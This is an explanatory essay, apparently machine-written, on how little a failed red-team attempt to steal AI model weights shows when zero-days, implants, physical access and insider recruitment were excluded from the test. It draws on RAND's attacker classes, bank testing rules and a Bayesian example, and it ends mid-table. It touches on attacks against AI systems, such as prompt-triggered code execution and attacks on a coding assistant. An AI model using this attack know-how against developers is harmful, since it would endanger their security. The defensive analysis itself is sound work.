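# What a failed red-team attack shows when the strongest attack vectors were excluded

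## Model weights, red teams and the attacks that tests leave out

A red team is a group that attacks an organisation as an adversary would, with its permission, to find out how well its defences work. AI developers hire red teams to try to steal their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The testers work under rules of engagement, written terms that set what they may attack, by what means and for how long. A failed attack is a test in which they do not reach their goal.

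Suppose a developer gives six experienced testers five weeks to copy the weights of its newest model. They send deceptive emails to staff, search for badly configured cloud storage and try to gain extra permissions for an ordinary employee account. They fail, and the developer announces that an expert red team could not steal its model. But the rules of engagement barred the testers from using previously unknown software flaws, planting hardware or code, entering buildings covertly, and bribing or pressuring employees. A foreign intelligence service could do all of these things. What can a reader conclude about the developer's chances against such a service?

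Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes simulated attacks by outside testers on the defences around the weights of Claude, the company's AI model, but does not give the results.

### Why a theft of weights is final

A language model produces text by running its input through a long series of calculations. Training adjusts the numbers used in those calculations until the output is good, and the final numbers are the model's weights. They are stored in files that take up terabytes for the largest models.

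Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) and the computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

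Stealing model weights means copying them, so the developer still has its own files and may not notice that anyone else has them. Unlike a stolen password, a stolen copy cannot be cancelled, and whoever holds it can make more. The thief can also run the model on outside machines, where, as Anthropic points out, the developer's monitoring and safeguards no longer apply. RAND knows of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that leaked irrecoverably, and cites press accounts of leaks at Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Because better security after a theft cannot protect a model that has already been copied, a developer needs to stop the first competent attempt.

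### Penetration tests and red-team exercises

The difference between a penetration test and a red-team exercise affects what a failure means, though people often use the terms loosely. In a penetration test, the testers examine a named system, such as a login service, and report every exploitable weakness they can find in the time available. In a red-team exercise, the testers pursue a goal and may combine any permitted means of reaching it. For instance, they might send an email that captures a password, then search for a server where that password gives more access than it should. Often only a few people at the organisation know about the exercise, so it also tests whether the defenders notice an intruder.

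RAND recommends ongoing penetration testing for a well-protected developer, along with penetration testing of buildings and physical access. It lists "advanced red-teaming" as a separate measure, carried out by an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the systems' design and code, and a remit that includes insider threats.

A failed red-team exercise is much more informative than a failed penetration test, which shows only that the testers found no way through one system. In a failed red-team exercise, the testers found no way to the goal by any route they tried, but they could try only the routes that the rules of engagement allowed.

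### Four kinds of attack that tests leave out

An attack vector is a distinct way of gaining access, such as a stolen password or a bribed employee. RAND identifies 38 that could help someone steal weights, and warns that in most cases weakness to a single one can be enough. An excluded vector is one that the testers were not allowed, not able or not willing to use. In the case above there were four kinds:

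- A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, or a working attack on such a flaw. A state can keep a stock of them and use one to enter a system whose owner has installed every available update.
- An implant is hardware or code secretly placed in a system to give lasting access. A state can tamper with equipment or software before the developer ever receives it, and make use of the access much later.
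- Close access is an operation that needs someone physically near or inside the target's premises or supply chain. A state can send trained officers to reach machines that no outsider can reach over a network.
- Recruitment means getting an insider to help by payment, persuasion or coercion. A state can look for an employee who already has access to the weights and is short of money, sympathetic or afraid.

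Attacks like these are not unusual for a large intelligence service. According to Washington Post reporting cited by RAND, US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and there were plans for millions of hardware and software implants.

Excluding one vector also rules out attacks that combine it with others. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a real campaign typically chains several vectors together. If recruitment is excluded, the testers lose every plan that begins with an insider's help and continues as an ordinary computer attack.

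### RAND's attackers and security levels

The scale now generally used to describe which attackers a defence can stop comes from the 2024 RAND report. It ranks attackers' operations in five classes, which RAND calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system reaches a security level if it can likely stop the class of operation with the same number.

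| Class of attacker | People and time | Budget | Other means | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or, for an insider, access to sensitive resources | SL3 |
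| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

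A system at SL2 or SL4 should stop most, though not all, operations of the matching class. The top level, SL5, now has a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which takes the term from RAND.

The six testers in the example worked a total of thirty person-weeks, which puts their effort between OC2 and OC3. An OC4 operation takes about 5,200 person-weeks, and an OC5 operation lasting only two years takes more than 100,000. So even with no rules to obey, the red team would put in far less effort than a state service.

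The classes also differ in what they can do. RAND asked experts how likely a single operation of each class would be to carry out each vector successfully. It scored their answers from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. Here are two of RAND's vectors for each of the four kinds of excluded attack.

| Kind of attack | RAND's vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
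|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days | Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Implants | Malicious placement of portable devices | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Implants | Compromise of services and equipment the organisation uses | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Close access | Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Close access | Evasion of physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
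| Recruitment | Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Recruitment | Candidate placement (getting one's own agent hired) | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The vectors that set states apart include a ready supply of zero-days, placing agents on the staff and evading physical access controls. In all, nine of the 38 vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5 (RAND's text counts eight). The nine also include attacks that read signals leaking from electronic equipment and, at the extreme, armed break-ins and military takeover.

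RAND estimates that a criminal syndicate (OC3) has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of finding and using an individual zero-day, and it gives the same range for bribery. A red team with no zero-days and no recruited staff therefore lacks methods that criminals, and not only states, can often use, so its failure does not show that the developer can keep criminals out. RAND's advice on SL3 is that a defender must assume the attacker may be an insider or may hold zero-days. That advice is relevant to the leading developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

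The experts counted a vector as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even when other steps remained, so these scores are not the chances of a theft. The experts also assumed an average technology company with SL1 security, and a better-defended developer would presumably face lower figures. They agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the weaker classes, and differed widely on zero-days at scale, so the estimates are least reliable for the attackers who matter most here. RAND suspected that its assessments were, if anything, too low, because most operations by highly resourced states never become public and some methods are probably unknown to outside experts.

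### Why testers leave these attacks out

There are respectable reasons for every one of the four exclusions, and a developer that imposes them is not necessarily trying to flatter itself.

The first limit on a red team is legal. A developer can consent to an attack on its own systems, but it cannot consent on behalf of its cloud provider, equipment suppliers or office landlord, and it cannot make real extortion lawful. RAND's definitions of OC4 and OC5 include "legal cover" among the resources that a state gives its operators, and a commercial testing firm has no equivalent.

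Testing these attacks can also harm people and disrupt services. An employee who accepts a staged bribe may lose their career over an offer no real attacker made, and one who receives a staged threat will be frightened. A guard who meets a tester at night does not know that the break-in is authorized, so either of them could be injured. An untried attack on a live system may crash it while customers depend on it.

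To illustrate how people usually price attacks, RAND uses a figure of $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit that lets an attacker run code remotely through the Chrome browser. That is half the budget of an OC3 operation, for one tool that may not even lead to the weights. States maintain such tools anyway and can reuse them, so each additional attack costs them much less.

Secrecy also keeps strong attacks out of tests. A tester who uses a zero-day normally has to tell the client about it, and it loses its value once the vendor fixes the flaw. Anyone who holds a valuable zero-day, especially a government agency, therefore has good reason not to use it in a test. Private testers may also not know the best methods. RAND found that even some senior security experts were unfamiliar with certain offensive tools or believed them infeasible.

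A developer may also see little point in paying a red team to imitate an attacker it does not claim to stop. Anthropic's 2025 security standard excludes any state programme that targets the company specifically, for example through new chains of attack or compromised insiders. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level backing and can build such chains from zero-days. Anthropic kept these limits in its February 2026 risk report and added that defending against such attackers would take more investment than it had yet achieved. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the limits were still in place in August, when the company wrote that no frontier developer has reached that level of defence. These limits define what the defence is meant to stop rather than what a red team may try, but a test of that defence would probably have similar limits.

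None of these reasons constrains a hostile state, and the attacks that are illegal, dangerous, expensive or secret are mostly those at which states have the greatest advantage. The excluded attacks are therefore far from a random sample of the possible attacks, and a reader cannot assume that they would have fared about as badly as the tested ones.

### The limited attacker and the full attacker

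The problem is easier to state with two hypothetical attackers. The limited attacker has only the means that the red team used, including its staff and its five weeks. The full attacker, such as a top-tier state service, also has the excluded vectors.

The limited attacker steals the weights with probability *p*<sub>L</sub>, and the full attacker does so with probability *p*<sub>F</sub>. The full attacker can do everything the limited attacker can and need not use its other tools, so *p*<sub>F</sub> ≥ *p*<sub>L</sub>. RAND's classes follow the same ordering, since each includes the capacities of all the classes below it.

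If six testers copy the weights in five weeks, the full attacker could have done it too, but their failure does not show that the full attacker would also fail. Suppose the test is good enough to justify concluding from their failure that *p*<sub>L</sub> is at most 5 per cent. This does not put an upper bound on *p*<sub>F</sub>, which could be 5 per cent or 95.

The thesis to be tested is that a failed limited attack can at best bound a system's resistance to an attacker with the same limits. If the team was careless or had far too little time, the failure would not establish even that much.

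A failed red-team attack may still be evidence about the excluded vectors, but only if they offer no way around the defence that stopped the testers. Model weights are so large that a thief has to move terabytes of data, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. It hopes eventually to make undetected theft very difficult even for an intruder who has already compromised much of the rest of its systems. If testers who began deep inside the network could not get past such a limit, their failure might be some evidence about a state's chances too. But a state might avoid the limit by recruiting the administrator in charge of it or carrying a disk out of the building.

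## Listing what the test left out

Before deciding what a failed attack shows, a reviewer needs to know which attack vectors the testers used and how hard they tried each one. The rules of engagement list only what was permitted, and the testers may have lacked the time or skill to try all of it. The reviewer also needs the testers' log of what they did and when, and interviews with both the testers and the defenders.

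### Reconstructing the scope

The reviewer first lists every vector that the rules of engagement bar, then checks the log for an attempt at each vector they allow. If the log has no entry for a vector, the testers probably did not try it, and the reviewer should ask them why in the interviews. If a tester remembers an attempt that is missing from the log, the defenders' records may contain a trace of it.

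The European Union's rules for testing banks don't apply to AI developers, but they are a good guide to which documents a reviewer can ask developers for. Under the rules, adopted in February 2025, systemically important banks and other large financial firms must undergo red-team tests. Before the attack begins, the testers must write a plan that lists the techniques they may and may not use, including ethical limits on deceiving staff. Afterwards they must report the attack paths that failed as well as those that succeeded, any departure from the plan and any help they received. The firm must also explain why it left any critical function out of the test.

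An official certificate is much less useful. The EU's attestation of a completed test must give the dates, the functions in scope and the length of the attack in days, but it need not list any attack techniques.

The reviewer should also find out what the testers were capable of. Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), part of its framework for testing financial firms, testers should disclose each team member's experience and explain how the team's skills suit the target, for example if most of its systems run on Linux. At an AI developer, the equivalent question is whether anyone on the team had ever attacked the software that trains and runs large models.

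### Five marks for each vector

The reviewer then gives each vector one of five marks:

- **Tried at full strength:** the testers used the vector with all the means that the attacker in question would bring to it.
- **Tried in weakened form:** the testers used it under a limit that the attacker would not face, such as a ban on telephoning staff.
- **Granted to the testers:** the developer handed over what the vector would have gained, such as a working password, so that the team could test later steps.
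- **Not tried:** the testers made no attempt, whatever the reason.
- **Unknown:** the records and interviews do not settle the matter, perhaps because a government tester will not say what it withheld.

The reviewer has to name the attacker before marking any vector, because an attempt that matches the full strength of a criminal gang may be weak by the standards of a state. When the developer claims that its defences held, the reviewer should count a vector as untried if it is unknown whether the testers tried it. If the testers were granted a vector, the test is no evidence that the step is difficult, because they never had to carry it out.

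Here is how the marks might look for ten of RAND's 38 vectors in the earlier example of six testers and five weeks. The attacker is a criminal syndicate (OC3), and the reasons in the last column are hypothetical. RAND's scores run from 1 (least likely to succeed) to 5 (most likely).

| RAND's vector | Scores, OC1 to OC5 | Mark | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving people) | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | Weakened | Emails only, with no telephone calls |
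| Exploitation of exposed credentials | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | Granted | The developer supplied an ordinary employee's account |
| Expanding illegitimate access | 2, 3, 5, 5, 5 | Full strength | Three testers worked on it for all five weeks and ran out of ideas |
| Incorrect configuration | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | Weakened | The testers examined cloud storage and nothing else |
| Additional, less secure copies of sensitive data | 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 | Unknown | The log has no entry on backups, but one tester recalls a search |
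| Prompt-triggered code execution | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 | Not tried | Nobody on the team knew how |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | Not tried | Barred by the rules |
| Compromise of code the organisation builds into its own | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | Not tried | Barred by the rules |
| Physical access to devices in other locations | 1, 1, 3, 4, 5 | Not tried | Barred by the rules |
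| Extortion | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | Not tried | Barred by the rules |

How much the five untried vectors matter depends on the attacker. For amateurs (OC1), four of the five score 1, so the testers left out little that such an attacker could use. For criminal syndicates, four score 4 and one scores 3. For the top state operations (OC5), four score 5 and one scores 4. A developer that claimed to stop OC5 operations would also have to justify the one "full strength" mark again for far more expert attackers.

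The team did not try prompt-triggered code execution, in which a crafted input makes the software around a model run the attacker's code, because it lacked the skill, although the rules allowed it. RAND estimates that even a lone professional (OC2) has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success with this attack. The developer could close this gap in the test by hiring one more tester with the right skill, which would raise none of the legal and ethical difficulties of a staged bribe.

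RAND's scores help a reviewer decide which gaps matter most, but they are rough. RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of whom commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The experts largely agreed about ordinary computer attacks, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, which cover most of what the example's rules exclude. Each score describes the most capable attacker in a class, so a typical syndicate might do worse. The scores date from May 2024, and RAND warned that seven of the vectors, including social engineering and prompt-triggered code execution, could change very rapidly. A reviewer should look for newer evidence on those seven.

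A full review would cover all 38 vectors and leave a row for methods that nobody has listed. A developer's other secrets would need a different list. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 vectors for the techniques and know-how behind a model, and the experts they consulted rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. By contrast, bribery and extortion score only 1 for the two weakest classes in RAND's table for weights. A test that excludes recruitment therefore leaves a larger gap if the developer also wants to draw conclusions about its research secrets.

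### Written exclusions: the rules for testing banks

A written exclusion is a limit stated in the contract or rules of engagement. Regulators have tested banks this way for years (the Bank of England since 2014), and their rules are a useful comparison for a developer's exclusions.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) advises firms to prohibit certain acts in their contracts with testers. These include blackmail, threatening or bribing employees, destroying equipment without authorisation, changing data or systems in an uncontrolled way, deliberately interrupting critical functions, attacking systems outside the agreed scope and disclosing the results without authorisation.

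The binding EU rules came a month after the framework. They prohibit the first five acts on the framework's list but leave out bribery, threats and blackmail. Testers still may not bribe anyone, because they remain subject to criminal law and their plan must set ethical limits on deception. But the regulation doesn't settle whether a particular test excluded recruitment, so a reviewer has to check the contract and the test plan.

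European rules allow some of the other attacks in the example. The EU requires external red teams to know about developing exploits and breaking into buildings. The ECB notes that some national versions of TIBER-EU may let testers breach physical security to reach the network or plant a device. An AI developer therefore cannot justify barring physical entry and planted hardware by arguing that no responsible organisation tests them.

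British banks undergo a similar exercise called CBEST. The Bank of England's guide for participating firms, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, describes some limits in general terms. Testers must have permission for the systems they attack, so that they do not break the Computer Misuse Act, and they must observe some constraints that real attackers do not face. Such general wording probably excludes real bribery and blackmail, but a reviewer would still have to find out where the testers drew the line, such as whether they could pose as a recruiter and offer an engineer a well-paid job in return for information. The Bank also sees value in simulating malicious insiders, which gives testers the access of a recruited employee without anyone having to recruit one.

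### Unwritten exclusions: the Pentagon's red teams

Other limits can weaken an attack without being written into the contract as exclusions. A team may have too little time, too few people or only ordinary tools. It may make no effort to hide, or the defenders may know that it is coming.

The Pentagon has documented the problem in its own red teams. Its Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees cyber tests of US weapons and military networks. According to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity*, red teams more often had difficulty breaking into networks or keeping access in the 2018 fiscal year. One Army team took part in more than 200 events and increasingly needed extra time to reach its objectives. DOT&E attributed this partly to better defences and partly to the team having too little time to prepare the attacks it was supposed to imitate. Anyone who saw only the results would have attributed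 all of the difficulty to better defences.

DOT&E found that the red teams lacked the time and money to develop new tools. The best teams had more work than they could handle, and many of the most skilled testers had left for commercial jobs. DOT&E warned that tests without a fully realistic attacker could leave military users and network owners with "a false sense of confidence" about the attacks they faced.

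The next year's findings were worse. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* covers more than 60 tests across 36 acquisition programmes, and in most of them the simulated threats were significantly more limited than DOT&E would expect from an advanced adversary. DOT&E now said the gap between its red teams and hostile states was widening, and repeated its warning about false confidence. The National Security Agency had certified all the teams, but most operated at a moderate threat level or below, and none could routinely operate at the level of an advanced state. Several had lost so much skill that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively.

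More time seems to have helped. In 2019 DOT&E paid for longer operations at six military commands, where red teams could stay on the networks and probe selected areas in depth. Such operations found critical vulnerabilities that were previously undetected.

These findings are several years old and concern military teams, so they do not measure the commercial teams that AI developers hire today. But if certified government testers could fall so far short of a state attacker, a reviewer should want more than a certificate or a phrase such as "nation-state-level red team" before giving a vector the top mark.

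Time is the easiest of the unwritten limits to check. The EU sets a minimum of 12 weeks for the active attack, and the Bank of England suggests about 14 weeks for the penetration-testing phase of CBEST. The testers in the example had five weeks. Even a test that meets the EU's minimum can be small, since the EU accepts a team of one manager and two testers. Working full-time for 12 weeks, they would put in 36 person-weeks, slightly more than the 30 in the example and far less than a criminal syndicate could. The reviewer should also check the log to see how the testers divided their time, because a vector tested for one afternoon deserves a lower mark than one tested for a month.

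The reviewer should ask whether the testers built or bought any tools for this target. A team whose log shows no advanced tools may still have been capable. DOT&E analysed four years of military exercises and found that red teams preferred stolen credentials to software vulnerabilities. Red teams and real attackers both like stolen credentials because defenders are less likely to notice them. The reviewer therefore needs to know whether the testers chose the simpler method or had no alternative.

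The meaning of an early detection depends on how stealthy the testers were. If they used noisy tools and the defenders caught them in the first week, the result is evidence that the defenders can catch careless intruders. Under the EU's rules, a test can continue in secret after someone detects it. If the developer instead stopped the test at that point, the testers could not try again with a quieter method, as a real attacker might.

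Defenders may also learn of a test by accident. The ECB advises testers to give the control team (the few people at the firm who manage the test) a list of the domain names, email addresses and file fingerprints they will use, so that the team can tell the test from a real attack. If anyone passes the list to the defenders, they can block the testers on the first day. The reviewer should ask who received the list and whether the defenders changed their filters shortly before the attack began.

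### When a developer chooses the scope to get a good result

A developer that wants a good result can leave out the systems it knows to be weak, pay for a short test, and truthfully announce that experts failed to steal the weights.

The Bank of England requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect that a firm has manipulated a test "to show a more positive result". Its examples are excluding vulnerable or important systems from the scope, telling system owners or security staff about the test, manipulating the final report and putting undue pressure on the testers. In CBEST, the regulator also identifies which of the firm's services matter, and the firm must give reasons for the systems it proposes to test. An AI developer that commissions its own test may decide for itself which services matter and which systems to test. Its testers may have no regulator to report to and may want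 to keep the developer as a client.

A reviewer can look for exclusions that are broader than the reasons for them. The law is a good reason not to pay a real bribe, but it does not explain why testers could not phone the help desk and pretend to have forgotten a password. Concern about crashing a live system might justify care with that system, but not a ban on attacking an identical copy.

The developer's own risk register, a list of known risks that RAND recommends keeping from SL3 upwards, is another useful check on the scope. If a system ranks near the top of the register but is outside the scope, the developer should have to explain why. The same applies if the scope leaves out the systems that store the weights or control who can log in, since RAND expects an advanced red team to pay particular attention to both.

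Dates can also reveal that the scope was manipulated. The reviewer should ask for every version of the rules of engagement and compare the changes with the log. A restriction added the day after the testers found a promising route is much more suspicious than one both sides agreed at the start. Drafts of the final report are worth requesting for the same reason. In CBEST, the regulator can demand all drafts from the firm, and a developer could offer its reviewer the same access.

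In the example, the missing log entry on backups is worth pursuing. Suppose an early draft of the rules includes the backup servers but the signed version does not, and the tester who remembers searching them turns out to be thinking of a different client. The mark then changes from "unknown" to "not tried", and the developer has to explain why it removed from the rules a place where copies of the weights may be stored. RAND estimates that a criminal syndicate has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of exploiting less secure copies of this kind, and that a state has a more than 80 per cent chance.

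## How far a failed attack should change what we believe

When testers can't use the strongest attack vectors, their failure should count for much less than a success would. A success shows that an attacker with access to those vectors could succeed too, but a failure doesn't show that such an attacker would fail.

A failed attack can still make it slightly more likely that the full attacker would also fail. In the example below, the probability that the weights are safe from the full attacker rises from 5 to about 8 per cent.

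### When a success carries over to a stronger attacker

The inference from success assumes that the full attacker has every means the limited attacker has. This is true by definition for the two hypothetical attackers, but a reviewer comparing a real red team with a real state has to check it.

Testers sometimes have advantages that a state lacks. In the example, the developer supplied an ordinary employee's account. If the testers had reached the weights from that account, they would have shown what a state could do once it had such an account, but not that it could get one. Testers who have read the design documents and source code also know things that an outsider might have to steal first. A well-funded intelligence service could probably make up for most of these advantages by stealing a password or recruiting an employee, so the assumption is fairly safe for the full attacker, but less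 safe for a criminal gang.

Red-team results go out of date, whether the attack succeeded or failed. According to *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), every security claim holds only for a given system, a given model of the attacker, and a limited time. A developer can close the route that a successful team used, and a software update can open a route that did not exist when an unsuccessful team looked.

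### What testing can rule out

Software engineers have long known about this asymmetry. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew of exceptions. If a function accepts only a few inputs, a tester can try them all, and even if the inputs are endless, a test can rule out bugs for the ones tried. A red team can occasionally do something similar. If forty accounts have permission to read the weight files, the testers can check all forty for a missing second login step, but they cannot try every way of deceiving the people who use those accounts.

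*A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) explains why Dijkstra's warning applies so strongly to security. It distinguishes obligations, which require a system to do something, from prohibitions, which forbid it. "The security team must be able to cut off a download" is an obligation, and one demonstration is enough to verify it. Most security requirements are prohibitions, such as "No outsider may copy the weights." A single theft refutes this one, but testers who can observe only inputs and outputs see a sample of the system's behaviour, and they cannot infer from it what else the system might do.

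Torabi Dashti and Basin prove that such testing can never verify a nontrivial prohibition, regardless of how many inputs there are. Even a tester who has tried every input must assume that the system will respond the same way next time. That assumption is reasonable for a login page but poor for people, since an employee who ignores a deceptive email on Monday may open a similar one on Friday.

Matt Bishop's *About Penetration Testing* (2007) argues that neither the testers nor their client should call a system secure because a penetration test found no flaws. In Bishop's view, the testers can say at most that the specific flaws they looked for and failed to find are absent. Even that is too strong if the search was short, because testers can miss a flaw they are looking for.

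Even a mathematical proof of security holds only under the conditions it assumes. Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, and showed that the system would keep information confidential under a stated policy. Four years later, researchers discovered Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to run. The proof had not covered timing, much as a red-team test that excludes bribery does not show whether a state could succeed by bribing an administrator.

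### Herley's argument and the replies to it

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that the asymmetry arises because security concerns the future. A system is secure if bad outcomes will not happen, and nobody can observe that something will never happen. A break-in therefore shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't show that nobody will ever guess it.

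Herley's main conclusion is that observation can refute a claim that defences are sufficient, but not a claim that a defence is necessary. One theft would refute the claim that a set of defences is enough to prevent theft. To refute the claim that the weights cannot be safe without a particular defence, someone would have to find a system that is safe without it, and nobody can observe that a system is safe. New attacks therefore keep giving defenders reasons to add measures, while no observation gives them a reason to remove one. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) uses this result to explain why organisations accumulate security controls. It also means that a developer should not use a failed attack to justify dropping a control. If the testers fail while a monitoring tool is switched off, that tool might still stop a different attacker.

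A developer has to state the conditions of its claim if others are to check it. Herley's example of a bad condition is "a sufficiently motivated attacker", which is so vague that nobody can establish whether an attacker has met it. The claim that "six testers of this skill, using these methods, cannot copy the weights in five weeks" can be checked, because another such team could refute it by succeeding.

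The developer's critics face a similar problem. Herley points out that a successful attack can refute the assumption that attackers cannot do something, but no observation can refute the assumption that they can. Someone who insists that a state could certainly bribe one of this developer's employees is making an assumption that cannot be refuted. It may well be right, and RAND's scores for bribery support it, but a reviewer should ask the critic for reasons too.

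Some philosophers and computer scientists think Herley puts too much weight on refutation. Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) make this case in *Practicing a Science of Security*, a reply to a later paper by Herley and Paul van Oorschot. They argue that philosophers of science no longer accept the idea that science consists of attempts to falsify statements. Karl Popper, who proposed that idea, said little about how to design reliable observations, which they consider more important. They would rather ask whether the evidence justifies generalising from particular cases, and they favour explanations of how a thing works.

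After a failed attack, the reviewer should find out why the testers failed and whether the same obstacle would stop a state. Suppose they failed because no employee account had permission to reach the servers that hold the weights. A state with a zero-day in the software that enforces permissions might not need an account, so this obstacle might not stop it.

Böhme agrees with Herley that nobody can guarantee security permanently, but is more hopeful about progress. On this view, an attack that works despite a defence is a counterexample to the defenders' claims. They improve those claims by repairing both the system and the method that missed the flaw, then looking for another counterexample. A failed attack doesn't provide one, so the developer learns less from it than from a successful attack.

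These replies make a good case that evidence can be valuable without being conclusive, but they do not justify concluding that the full attacker would fail because the limited one did. How much weight the failure deserves depends on probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer considers three cases, exactly one of which is true. In the first, both the limited attacker and the full attacker can win, because there is a route to the weights that someone with the testers' means could use, and the full attacker has all of those means. In the second, only the full attacker can win. In the third, neither can.

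Before the test, the reviewer gives these cases probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The figures are illustrative, though the low one for "neither" is consistent with Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can yet stop the most capable attackers. The reviewer also estimates that if the limited attacker can win, the testers have an 80 per cent chance of finding a successful attack. In the test, they do not find one.

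To update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, the reviewer multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a failed attack in that case, then divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.60.

| Case | Before the test | Chance that the testers fail | Product | After the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limited attacker can win | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.167 |
| Only the full attacker can win | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
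| Neither can win | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.083 |

The weights are safe from the limited attacker in the second and third cases, so the probability that they are safe from that attacker rises from 0.50 to 0.83. They are safe from the full attacker only in the third case, so the probability that they are safe from that attacker rises from 0.05 to 0.083. A developer could truthfully say that the test had greatly increased confidence in its defences, but that statement would badly mislead a reader who was thinking of a foreign intelligence service.

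The result cannot help the reviewer choose between the second and third cases, because the testers were certain to fail in both. "Only the full attacker" was nine times as probable as "neither" before the test, and it still is. Both became more probable only because the first case became less probable.

A better test under the same rules would not change this. If the testers were certain to find any route open to the limited attacker, their failure would eliminate the first case, and the probability of "neither" would rise to 0.05 divided by 0.50, or 0.10. With these starting probabilities, no failed attack could raise it further, regardless of how many testers the developer hired or how long they worked. A successful attack would have reduced the probability that the weights were safe from both attackers to zero.

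Whatever the starting figures, a failed attack divides the probability of "neither" by the probability of failure that the reviewer had assigned beforehand. Here the reviewer had assigned 0.60, so the probability of "neither" grew by two thirds. If the reviewer had been 95 per cent sure that the testers would fail, it would have grown by only about a twentieth, so a developer that hires a weak team learns almost nothing when the team fails.

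The example treats each attacker as either able or unable to win, so it leaves out the statistical limits that repeated tests can place on an attacker's chance of success. It also assumes that the reviewer knows what the testers excluded, which may not be true if the testers work for a government.

### Does a good defence against weak attacks suggest a good defence in general?

A developer might object that the example treats its defences as unrelated. A company that installs updates promptly, limits what each account can do and notices intruders is probably well run, and so more likely to vet its staff and inspect its hardware. Bishop accepts a mild version of this, saying that when testers look for specific flaws and do not find them, the result can give some idea of the overall security of a system's design and implementation.

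The objection is reasonable, but it is about the starting probabilities. In the example, the reviewer assumed that one in ten of the developers that can stop the limited attacker can also stop the full one (0.05 out of 0.50). Someone who believes that good security in one area usually means good security in others would choose a higher proportion. With three in ten, the starting probability of "neither" is 0.15, the failed attack raises it to 0.25, and a perfect test would raise it to 0.30. The more optimistic reviewer's final figure is much higher mostly because of a belief about developers in general, which the testers did not test.

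To support that belief, the developer would need to know how companies that withstood weak attacks fared against strong ones. Such evidence is scarce, and some of it is discouraging. *ASTRA* (2025) reports that automated attacks on one defended AI coding assistant succeeded 22 per cent of the time with an earlier method and over 90 per cent with a better one.

There are also reasons to expect the connection to be weak. The people who configure login systems are usually not the people who screen job applicants or buy servers, so one department can be excellent while another is careless. Budgets are also limited, so money spent on the defences that testers will attack is not available for the rest. And when a developer such as Anthropic says it is not trying to stop certain state programmes, we would expect it to succeed against weaker attackers whether or not it could resist a state.

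The objection is strongest when both attackers must get past the same barrier, such as Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave its systems. But a reviewer who is told only that the attack failed cannot know whether the testers reached that barrier.

### What the record of the test can add

The record of a failed red-team test can help show whether the developer could stop an attack by a state, though the verdict alone does not. It describes how far the testers got, what stopped them and when the defenders noticed. Some of these details are more likely if the developer could stop a state than if it could not.

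Suppose the record shows fast detection, which the reviewer has defined as the defenders noticing the testers within a day of their first successful login. A developer that can stop a state must be good at noticing quiet intruders, so the reviewer estimates that the probability of fast detection in a failed attack is 0.8 if neither attacker can win, 0.4 if only the full attacker can, and 0.3 if the limited attacker can. Repeating the earlier calculation, starting from the probabilities after the failure, gives these results.

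| Case | After the failure | Chance of fast detection | If detection was fast | If detection was slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
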